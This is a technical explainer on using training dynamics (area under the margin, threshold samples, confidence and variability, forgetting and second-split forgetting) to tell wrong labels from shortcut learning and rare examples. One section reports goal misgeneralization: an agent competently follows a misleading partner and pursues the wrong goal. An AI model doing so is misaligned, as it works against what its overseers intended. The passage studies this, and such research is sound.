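# Distinguishing supervisor error from model misgeneralization using training dynamics

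## Why a model's disagreement with a label has two opposite explanations

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples paired with answers, called labels. The labels come from a supervisor, which can be a human annotator, an automatic rule or another model. Training usually brings the model's answers into agreement with the labels. For some examples, though, the model keeps giving a different answer long after it has learned the rest, and someone then has to decide whether the label or the model is wrong.

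Suppose a network is trained to classify photographs of animals, and one training photograph shows an animal standing on grass. The label is "camel", but the network keeps outputting "cow" over repeated passes through the data. The animal may be a cow that the annotator mislabeled, or it may be a camel that the network misclassifies because it has learned to rely on the background. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes the second failure in a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures and most photographs of camels in deserts, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most training examples but is not what the task is about.

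If the annotator made a mistake, the remedy is to remove or correct the label. If the network relies on the grass, the photograph should get more weight, because it is one of the few training examples that can correct that reliance. Confusing the two cases means either discarding a useful example or giving more weight to a wrong label.

Both explanations are plausible. *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)* found that 42% to 48% of the mistakes made by the five most accurate vision models on a benchmark of difficult photographs were on images whose labels the study flagged as wrong. Those are test labels, but training labels come from the same kind of process. Label errors can also become more common as people reuse data. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever (2026)* estimates that benchmarks built from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet.

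### How a network resists a label and later fits it

For each input, the network computes one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose the photograph gets a logit of 4 for "cow", 1 for "camel" and 0 for "horse". The probabilities are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The loss measures how badly these probabilities match the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the assigned label. If that label is "camel", the loss is about 3.1. If the network had given "camel" a probability of 0.95, the loss would be 0.05. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps that reduce the average loss, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. A held-out example is one the network does not train on, so the network cannot get it right by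 memorizing its label.

The photograph's loss of 3.1 produces a large gradient toward "camel", but the network can still go many epochs without fitting that label, because thousands of other photographs affect the same parameters. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains how this changes during training. An example's gradient on the logit of class $k$ is proportional to $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the assigned label and 0 for every other class. Early in training, this difference has a similar size for all examples, so each update roughly follows their average gradient, which is determined mostly by the majority. As the network fits the majority, $p$ approaches $y$ for those examples and their gradients shrink. Meanwhile, the gradients from examples that conflict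 with the majority grow until they dominate the updates. A model with enough parameters can then fit these examples one at a time. The paper proves that this happens even in a linear classifier with two classes, so it is not specific to deep networks.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed the process on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing 20% of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. At epoch 5 the network gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabeled images. It had fitted half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18, and 98% of them by epoch 200. (The order is not a law: Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, saw it in small language models learning addition, while *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence (2026)* reports arithmetic tasks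 on which the wrong labels went in first.)

This mechanism depends on whether an example pushes the network in the same direction as the majority, regardless of whether its label is correct. If most training images with green backgrounds show cows, a correctly labeled camel on grass pushes against the majority, so the network can be slow to fit it, just as with a mislabeled example. According to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), a converged network uses a shared rule to classify the examples that follow the shortcut and fits the exceptions through adjustments specific to each input. By then the loss no longer separates the two groups, but a fixed perturbation of the input changes the network's answer far more often on the exceptions.

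### Four kinds of example

The shortcut points to the correct answer on a bias-aligned example and to a wrong one on a bias-conflicting example. Either kind of example can be labeled correctly or incorrectly, so there are four cases. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) illustrates them with photographs of camels. The table adapts that scheme to the animal on the grass, for a network that classifies by the background alone.

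| Photograph | Label | Kind of example | Network's answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | "cow" (correct) | Bias-aligned | "cow" | Keep as it is |
| Camel on grass | "camel" (correct) | Bias-conflicting | "cow" | Keep and give more weight |
| Cow on grass | "camel" (wrong) | Bias-aligned | "cow" | Remove, or correct to "cow" |
| Camel on grass | "cow" (wrong) | Bias-conflicting | "cow" | Correct to "camel", then give more weight |

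An overseer who sees only the label and the network's answer can't distinguish the correctly labeled camel from the mislabeled cow, because both have the label "camel" and the answer "cow". Methods that select high-loss examples therefore pick up both, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

The camel labeled "cow" is harder to detect because it produces no disagreement. The wrong label matches the shortcut, so the network fits it immediately, and a search that starts from disagreements misses it. If the annotator had written "horse" instead, the network would disagree with the label, but both would be wrong, and replacing the label with the network's answer would only change the error from "horse" to "cow".

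How often wrong labels match a shortcut depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. Uniform errors fall at random over examples and classes, as in the MNIST experiment. Systematic errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, as when a hurried annotator also relies on the background. Human errors tend to be systematic. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited (2021)* compared human labeling mistakes with random synthetic ones on the same small photographs and found that networks fit the human mistakes more easily. It attributes this to annotators erring on misleading or ambiguous images. An image that misleads a person may well lead the network to the same wrong label.

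A disagreement alone does not show whether the model or the label is wrong. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 photographs are bias-conflicting, 5% of the labels are wrong independently of that, there are only two classes, and the network applies the shortcut perfectly. It will disagree with the label on 475 mislabeled bias-aligned photographs and 475 correctly labeled bias-conflicting ones, so the label is right in half of the disagreements. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the counts become 95 and 495, and the label is right in 84% of the disagreements. The network behaves identically in both cases, so judging which explanation is more likely requires knowing the rates of wrong labels and bias-conflicting photographs, and an overseer usually knows neither.

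### Rare, complex and ambiguous examples

A model can also resist a label when there is no annotation error or shortcut. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of examples where this happens. Rare examples belong to a subpopulation with only a handful of members in the dataset, such as the only two photographs of white camels. Complex examples belong to a group that takes a more elaborate rule, or more data, to learn, such as color photographs of objects when the same network is also trained on handwritten digits.

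Bias-conflicting examples are usually rare, but the network has a rule that gives a definite wrong answer for them. For other rare examples, such as a photograph of a white camel, the network may not have a good rule yet. These examples should be kept even if the network learns them slowly, and ideally more photographs like them should be added. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that a network had learned last, test accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

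How difficult an example is depends on the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment (2025)* sorted preference data (pairs of chatbot answers with a label for the better one) by how hard each example was for language models of different sizes. It classed 63.7% of the examples as easy for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81.3% as easy for one with 14 billion. The examples near a model's limit had correct labels, and many of them involved long calculations. Learning them requires a more capable model or more training, and relabeling them would do harm.

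It is less clear what makes a label wrong when the example is ambiguous. A photograph of a cow and a camel, for instance, has two defensible labels. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) treat the truth in such cases as a probability for each label given the input, and count a label as wrong if its true probability falls below some threshold. They acknowledge that the threshold is a choice. If 99% of inputs like this one belong to one class and 1% to another, whether the minority label is an error depends on what the model is for, and someone who cares about underrepresented cases may want to keep it. For ambiguous examples, it makes more sense to record the spread of acceptable labels than to look for a single correct one.

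Ambiguity and error often occur in the same item. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 500 items chosen from a collection known for disagreement. They explained each label, and at least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own. On 37.6% of the items, an annotator's second judgment removed a label entirely. The items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each after those removals. So disagreement among annotators does not establish that an item is ambiguous, and even an ambiguous item can have wrong labels.

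### Misgeneralization, and what a wrong verdict costs

The network that relies on the grass is a small example of what alignment researchers call misgeneralization, which means learning a rule that fits most of the training data but differs from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it using two settings of a model's parameters that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random starting point.

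In goal misgeneralization, a model remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. In one example, an agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skillfully and accumulated negative reward, whereas an agent acting at random would have scored around zero. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)*, which gave the first demonstrations of the problem, compares it to supervised models that use unreliable features. The comparison is limited because a classifier that confuses camels with cows isn't pursuing a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* warns that measures that usually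 improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong, because they can make the model better at pursuing that goal.

An overseer who wrongly trusts the label over the model teaches the model an error. In the MNIST experiment, accuracy on test images peaked at 97.3% within the first few epochs, then fell to 85.5% by the end of training, after the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels.

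Trusting the model when the label is right entrenches the model's shortcut, which can do more harm than trusting a wrong label. Waterbirds is a standard test dataset in which researchers paste waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water or land. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that an ordinary classifier trained on all the images reached 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. Without the 240 exceptions, the figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. An overseer who mistook those exceptions for labeling errors and deleted them would be left with the same reduced training set. Instructing a vision-language model to ignore the background did not solve the problem either, since its accuracy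 on the worst combination was only 70.6%.

A model's training dynamics, the record of how its answers change as it trains, are the easiest evidence to collect on whether the label or the model is wrong. This record shows how well a label fits with everything else the model has learned, mostly from other labels. George and colleagues note that detectors based on training dynamics rely on the unstated assumption that the model behaves very differently on correct and wrong labels. If most labels are right and the model has learned the intended rule, a label that fits poorly is probably wrong. But if the model has learned a shortcut, an equally poor fit is evidence that the model is wrong. The overseer therefore needs evidence besides the fit to tell which situation they are in.

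## Flagging resisted labels with the area under the margin

An overseer can measure how strongly a network resists a label from the scores the network produces during training. Suppose an annotator has labeled a photograph of a bird "dog". The photograph's own gradient raises its dog score, but gradients from the many correctly labeled birds that look like it raise its bird score, so its dog score stays below its bird score for most of training. For a photograph of a real dog, gradients from other dog photographs also raise the dog score, which eventually becomes the highest, even if the breed is unusual and this happens late. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed finding wrong labels by averaging the assigned label's score minus the highest other score over training.

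The margin of an example after epoch $t$ is the logit of its assigned label $y$ minus the highest logit of any other label:

$$M^{(t)}(x, y) = z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)$$

A negative margin means that the network currently gives a different answer. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average margin over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} M^{(t)}(x, y)$$

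The table tracks two photographs labeled "dog" over four epochs. One shows a bird, and the other shows a dog that is hard for the network to classify.

| Epoch | Bird: dog score | Bird: bird score | Bird: margin | Hard dog: dog score | Hard dog: best rival | Hard dog: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
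| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The bird's AUM is −5.8/4 = −1.45, and the dog's is 2.7/4 ≈ 0.68. Both margins are negative after the first epoch, so a single early measurement would flag both photographs. The average separates them because the dog's margin later rises enough to make its average positive. The bird's margin also starts to rise in the fourth epoch, as happens when a network begins to memorize a wrong label.

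Averaging also makes the ranking more stable. When Pleiss and colleagues ranked the same images with networks of different depths and designs, the AUM rankings had a correlation above 98%, compared with roughly 75% for rankings by the margin at a single epoch. Stable flags can still be wrong, because different networks trained on the same photographs can all learn the same shortcut.

### Setting the cut-off with deliberately wrong labels

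The overseer needs a cut-off for flagging examples, and zero is not always a good one. Pleiss and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels with random ones in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, most images with a negative AUM were mislabeled, but on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images also had a negative AUM.

An overseer with a trusted set, a small set of examples whose labels someone has checked, could use it to tune the cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues avoid the need for one by planting labels that are certain to be wrong. They call these examples threshold samples. The procedure for $N$ training examples in $c$ classes is:

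1. Pick $N/(c+1)$ examples at random and change their label to a new class, number $c+1$, that does not exist. The network gets one extra output for it.
2. Train on the whole set and record every example's margin at each epoch. Stop before the first drop in the learning rate.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs, the value that 99% of them fall below.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
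5. Repeat with different threshold samples, to judge the examples that lost their real labels in the first run.

With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the first step relabels about 4,091 of them, which makes the fake class roughly as common as each real one. Random labels from the existing classes would not work as well, because they could correct images that were already mislabeled. No image belongs in the fake class, so the network can fit these threshold samples only by memorizing them, as it does with ordinary wrong labels. The 99th percentile puts the cut-off near the top of the threshold samples' range, while ignoring the few that the network memorized unusually fast.

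The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. In the CIFAR experiments, the normal schedule divided it by ten after 150 of 300 epochs. After this drop, the network converges and memorizes the difficult and mislabeled examples, so Pleiss and colleagues stopped training before it. They also used fewer images per update, because noisier updates reduced memorization. Two runs of half the usual length take about as much compute as one normal training run.

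Later work supports the early stop. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) computed margins from a network's internal features as it fitted wrong labels. After forty epochs, the margins of the wrong labels overlapped those of the right ones, and flagging examples with negative margins found almost none of the errors. That test used margins from a single late model. Averaging over all epochs would retain some of the earlier evidence, but each epoch of memorization would dilute it.

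### How well AUM finds wrong labels

A detector's precision is the share of its flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags. When Pleiss and colleagues planted uniform errors at high rates, AUM reached at least 90% on both. It did worse on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet when errors were few.

Pleiss and colleagues also retrained networks after removing the flagged images. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform errors, a network trained on all the labels misclassified 43.3% of the test images. Removing the flagged images cut this to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% errors, the network trained on the AUM-cleaned set had a slightly lower error than the one trained only on correct labels (34.5% against 35.5%). They suggest that AUM had also removed images that were ambiguous or mislabeled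 in the original dataset.

The next table gives their results on datasets without planted errors. WebVision50 and Clothing100K consist of images scraped from the web, with labels taken from search queries. The other three have more carefully checked labels.

| Dataset | Share flagged | Test error, all data | Test error, flagged images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
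| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Lower test error is indirect evidence that the flagged labels were wrong, because the network could do better on average without those images even if some of them were correctly labeled. AUM also tends to flag bias-conflicting examples, and removing them from training hardly affects average test error if the test set contains few like them. The share of images flagged is not an estimate of a dataset's error rate either. AUM flagged 16.7% of the 100,000 clothing images but only 10.7% of the full collection of a million, possibly because a network needs longer to memorize a larger dataset.

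Removing flagged examples can also lower accuracy. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (*Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, 2025) applied AUM to models that add small decision trees one after another, with a cut-off of zero instead of threshold samples. On Covertype, a large dataset with very uneven classes, they moved 30% of the labels to another class in a fixed pattern. About 40% of the examples that AUM flagged in its first round had correct labels. Test accuracy was 76.9% when the flagged examples were left unchanged, 74.4% when they were deleted, and 73.8% when their labels were replaced with the model's predictions. Each figure comes from a single run.

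AUM remains a standard choice, and *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) selected it as one of three methods to test. How well it works depends on the network that produces the scores. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) treats tuning the training settings as crucial for detection because the quality of training dynamics is closely tied to the classifier's performance. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors also improve when the model is calibrated, so that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

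### Why recall collapses when errors are systematic

Threshold samples simulate label errors that cannot be predicted from the images, but systematic errors are easier for the network to fit. If annotators label 40% of all birds "dog" and never confuse birds with anything else, the network sees many birds labeled "dog", and learning from one helps it fit the others. Before it memorizes individual images, it gives every bird a probability of roughly 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog".

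Because of the softmax, a margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which makes it possible to estimate where each group would fall. Assume ten real classes, a fake class with 1/11 of the examples, and a network whose probabilities match how often each label occurs on similar images. With 40% wrong labels, the approximate margins are:

| Example | Uniform errors | Systematic errors |
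|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled bird | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Threshold sample showing a bird | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Mislabeled bird | −2.6 | −0.4 |

AUM flags the mislabeled bird when errors are uniform, because the bird's score falls below those of the threshold samples. When errors are systematic, its score is well above theirs, so AUM misses it.

Pleiss and colleagues tested this by moving labels to the next class in a fixed order. With 20% of labels moved, AUM still had high precision and recall, and removing the flagged images gave a test error of 10.3% on CIFAR-10, the lowest of any method they compared. (In the calculation above, the gap between mislabeled birds and threshold samples is half as wide at 20% as at 40%, so the spread among threshold samples may be enough to raise the cut-off past it.) Recall dropped at 30% and 40%. At 40%, removing the flagged images reduced the error only from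 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method reached 16.0%.

In the systematic column, the mislabeled bird still ranks below the correctly labeled one, so a better cut-off could separate them. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) dropped the threshold samples, used the error rate to decide how many examples to keep, and reselected those examples at every epoch. On a version of CIFAR-10 with systematic errors in half of the classes, this raised test accuracy from 83.0% to 88.2%. They changed the cut-off and the schedule together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The approach also needs an estimate of the error rate.

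No cut-off helps once most birds have the label "dog". The network then learns "dog" as the answer for birds, and AUM flags the correct labels instead. In an experiment by Eisenbürger and colleagues on another dataset, detection accuracy fell to about 50% when half of the labels were wrong in a fixed pattern, and fell further when more were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues expect such high rates of systematic error to be uncommon. That may be true of whole classes, but a supervisor who is right 95% of the time overall can still mislabel most members of a small group.

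AUM can still work when a supervisor's systematic errors are less concentrated. *DynClean* (2025) applied it to text in which an automatic rule had labeled names by looking up phrases in a knowledge base. The rule labeled the organization "Washington" as a person and missed "Tamil", which was not in the knowledge base. The method set separate cut-offs for phrases the rule had labeled as names and phrases it had not. On one collection, cleaning the labels raised a language model's F1 score from 76.1 to 85.5, compared with 91.3 when it was trained on human labels. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. One stated limitation is that the method discards some hard but correctly labeled examples.

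### Mapping confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, summarize the same training record with two numbers. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the assigned label over the epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}(y \mid x), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(p^{(t)}(y \mid x) - \mu\right)^2}$$

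Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low values of both, because the model gives the label a low probability throughout training. Ambiguous examples have high variability, because that probability changes a lot during training. Based only on the two scores in the earlier table, the mislabeled bird has a confidence of 0.20 and a variability of 0.07, which is typical of hard-to-learn examples. The hard dog has a confidence of 0.63 and a variability of 0.19, closer to the ambiguous examples.

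Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence indicates a wrong label by changing the labels of some easy examples and retraining the model. The changed examples moved toward the hard-to-learn region, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that this region usually contains wrong labels. But hard-to-learn and ambiguous examples also helped models on test data that differed from the training data, so discarding every hard-to-learn example can hurt performance on such data.

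Confidence, unlike the margin, does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other labels. A label with a probability of 0.3 has a positive margin if every other label has a lower probability, but a negative margin if a single other label has 0.7. *DynClean* set cut-offs the same way for confidence and AUM and found a large overlap in the examples they flagged, although AUM gave better results on all four of its datasets, by 1.3 to 2.2 points of F1.

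### Keeping examples that are hard but correct

AUM and confidence both reduce an example's history to an average, so a correct label that the network learns late can get the same score as a wrong one. Pan and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at how class probabilities change during training. In a human-labeled version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% of the labels wrong, some correctly labeled dogs had losses as high as those of cats labeled "dog". But for the dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, while for the mislabeled cats, "cat" rose slightly faster than "dog".

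Their method, confidence tracking, records the gap $d_c(t)$ between the probability of the assigned label and that of each other class $c$ at every epoch. It then applies the Mann–Kendall test, a standard test for trends, which compares every pair of epochs:

$$S_c = \sum_{k < j} \operatorname{sgn}\big(d_c(j) - d_c(k)\big)$$

Each pair of epochs adds 1 to $S$ if the gap is larger in the later epoch and subtracts 1 if it is smaller. In the earlier example, the hard dog's gap to its best rival grows in all six pairs, so $S$ is 6. The mislabeled bird's gap grows in two pairs, shrinks in three and ties in one, so $S$ is −1. Confidence tracking treats a label as probably correct only if the gaps to all other classes show an upward trend that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Four epochs are too few to meet that threshold. Pan and colleagues train for 30 epochs before they start selecting.

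They use the test to rescue examples that another method has rejected. Adding it to their version of AUM raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.2% to 89.7% with systematic errors and from 86.2% to 87.3% with human errors, but made almost no difference with uniform errors. Averaged over four kinds of error on CIFAR-100, the share of correct labels kept rose only from 84.1% to 85.6%, apparently because AUM was already keeping many of the late learners. The share rose much more, from 69.3% to 82.4%, for a method that sorts examples by their loss.

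The trend is informative only early in training, because the gaps of mislabeled examples also widen once the network starts memorizing them. Confidence tracking limits this memorization by leaving rejected examples out of later updates. It still assumes that networks learn correct labels first, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, use the entropy of the model's prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and zero when it is certain of one. Entropy tended to stay high during training for wrong labels, but also for some hard, correct ones. Li and colleagues therefore add up the entropy over all epochs, counting it as positive when the model's answer matches the label and negative when it does not. For the earlier examples,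 the sum is about −1.9 for the mislabeled bird and 1.0 for the hard dog, where the model disagreed with the label at one early epoch but agreed at three later ones. The cut-off again comes from examples moved to a fake class, but it is their mean score instead of the 99th percentile.

They compared the method with AUM on medical images, after planting label errors that followed a trained classifier's confusions. On photographs of skin lesions with 40% wrong labels, its F1 score for finding the wrong labels was 75.0, against 64.5 for AUM. At 30%, the scores were much closer, 67.3 and 66.0. The method also scored higher than AUM on errors that nobody had planted. On chest X-rays with labels extracted from written reports, which Li and colleagues checked against the majority vote of five radiologists, it scored 83.6 and AUM 80.3. On CIFAR-100 images labeled by people, the scores were 81.4 and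 74.5.

The sign accounts for much of this performance. Without it, the score on skin lesions with 40% errors fell from 75.0 to 60.8. Entropy is a weak measure of how strongly a model rejects a label, because it approaches zero as the model becomes certain. If a two-class network gives the assigned label a probability of 1%, that epoch adds only −0.06 to the sum, although the margin is −4.6. A network that relies on a shortcut can be just as certain when it is wrong.

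Li and colleagues also recommend using the whole training run, whereas Pleiss and colleagues stop early. Using only the first 75 of 150 epochs lowered F1 from 79.9 to 73.8 on skin lesions with 50% label errors. In a longer run, hard examples can offset their early disagreements, but the network may also memorize wrong labels. The right length therefore depends on how quickly the network memorizes.

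The method still flags many correct labels. On images of prostate tissue with half of the labels wrong, it flagged 14% of the correctly labeled benign patches and 26% of the correctly labeled patches from one grade of cancer. Li and colleagues argue that the method does not single out minorities, because the benign class was the smallest and had the lowest rate of false flags. But the benign class had about 4,100 patches and a label of its own, so the result is weak evidence about how the method treats a rare kind of example inside a larger class, such as a camel on grass among thousands of camels in deserts.

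## Using forgetting to separate wrong labels from rare examples

AUM can give the same low score to a wrong label and to a correct label that a network learns late, but forgetting may help distinguish them. If the network has only memorized a wrong label, it should forget that label more easily during further training than one that fits a pattern. Researchers look for this difference by recording when a network stops predicting a label it had already learned.

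### Counting forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when, during training, a network starts misclassifying an example it had classified correctly. "Correctly" means in agreement with the assigned label, even if that label is wrong. Forgetting happens because each update uses a small batch of examples, and a change that improves the answers on that batch can worsen the answers on others.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a version of MNIST with every image's pixels shuffled in the same way. Checking every example after every update would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a batch, which makes their counts lower bounds. They ranked examples the network never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely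 often.

They repeated the training with five random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The examples that the network learned and never forgot in any of the five runs made up 91.7% of MNIST, 75.3% of shuffled MNIST and 31.3% of CIFAR-10. These images showed the obvious features of their class, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten images were more ambiguous, such as a truck on a brown background.

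The network didn't need many of the never-forgotten examples. When Toneva and colleagues removed the least forgotten images and retrained, they could drop 30% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 50% of shuffled MNIST and 80% of MNIST and keep about the same test accuracy. They also removed blocks of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time. Accuracy generally fell further when the network had forgotten the removed images more often, but the drop was smaller again for the most forgotten images. They suspect that some of those were outliers or had wrong labels.

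### Why the count misses wrong labels

Counting how often a model forgets each example looked at first like a promising way to detect wrong labels. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most forgotten examples were mislabeled ones, and no mislabeled example was among the never-forgotten.

Maini and colleagues later got a much worse result. They compared detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (unrelated to AUM). This is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With 10% of the labels changed at random, the number of forgetting events had an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is below 0.5 because mislabeled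 examples tended to have fewer forgetting events than correctly labeled ones.

Maini and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks often learn wrong labels very late. If we check predictions once per epoch and the network first fits a wrong label in epoch 90 of 100, it can forget that label at most five times. If it first fits a hard but correct label in epoch 5, it has 95 more epochs in which to forget and relearn it. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about mislabeled images whose true class is easy to recognize. Early in training, the network keeps predicting the true class, so it has not yet learned the wrong label and the forgetting count stays at zero.

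The two results may also differ because of how the researchers treated labels that the network never fitted. Toneva and colleagues put these labels at the top of the ranking, whereas Maini and colleagues trained until the network had fitted every label.

Total forgetting across the training set is still useful for deciding when to stop training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) found that it rises when a model starts to fit wrong labels and then declines. The paper uses this pattern to choose a stopping point, which an overseer computing AUM also has to do.

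### Recording what a second split overturns

Maini and colleagues proposed second-split forgetting time, or SSFT, which measures how soon the network loses a label when it trains on other data. The procedure is:

1. Divide the training set at random into two equal splits, A and B.
2. Train the network on A until it fits every example, including the mislabeled ones.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, with the same settings.
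4. After each epoch on B, record the network's answer for every example in A.
5. Find the first epoch from which the answer never again matches the label.

If $\hat{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the network's answer for example $i$ after $t$ epochs on B, and $y_i$ is the assigned label, then

$$\text{SSFT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \geq t^*\}$$

Some examples never reach this point. To score the labels in B, an overseer has to repeat the procedure with the splits exchanged.

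First-split learning time (FSLT), the corresponding measure for training on A, is the first epoch from which the network always gives the assigned label. The made-up records below show how the measures can differ for a bird labeled "dog" and a hard but correctly labeled dog. A tick means the network's answer matches the label.

| Photograph | Epochs 1–6 on A | Forgetting events on A | FSLT | Epochs 1–6 on B | SSFT |
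|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird labeled "dog" | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ | 0 | 6 | ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 2 |
| Hard dog | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 2 | 6 | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | Never |

The network learns both labels for good at the same time, and the dog looks worse when judged by forgetting events. Only the training on B shows that the bird's "dog" label is fragile.

### Experiments on wrong, complex and rare examples

Maini and colleagues tested each kind of difficulty separately. To test wrong labels, they randomly changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels in both splits. The network learned many of the mislabeled images at the same time as correctly labeled ones. During training on B, it quickly forgot the mislabeled images but never forgot a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

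To test complex examples, they trained one network on both handwritten digits and color photographs, with each digit sharing a label with one kind of object. They again made 10% of the labels wrong. The network learned many of the correctly labeled photographs as slowly as the mislabeled ones, so FSLT confused the two groups, but SSFT separated them clearly.

For rare examples, they used the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five narrower classes, such as maples and palms within "trees". In each category, they kept 500 training images of one class and about 250, 125, 64 and 32 of the other four, and trained the network to name only the broad category. To separate the effect of rarity from other sources of difficulty, they varied which classes were rare across 20 runs. The network learned the rare classes later, but SSFT had little relation to how rare a class was. SSFT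 therefore can't identify rare examples by itself, but it can help separate them from wrong labels, because an example that the network learns late and then retains is more likely to be rare or complex than mislabeled.

The next table gives the AUC of several measures for finding the planted errors. Cumulative accuracy is the number of epochs on A in which the network gives the assigned label, and cumulative confidence is the sum of the probabilities it gives that label. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

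| Dataset | Forgetting events | FSLT | Cumulative accuracy | Cumulative confidence | SSFT | FSLT and SSFT combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
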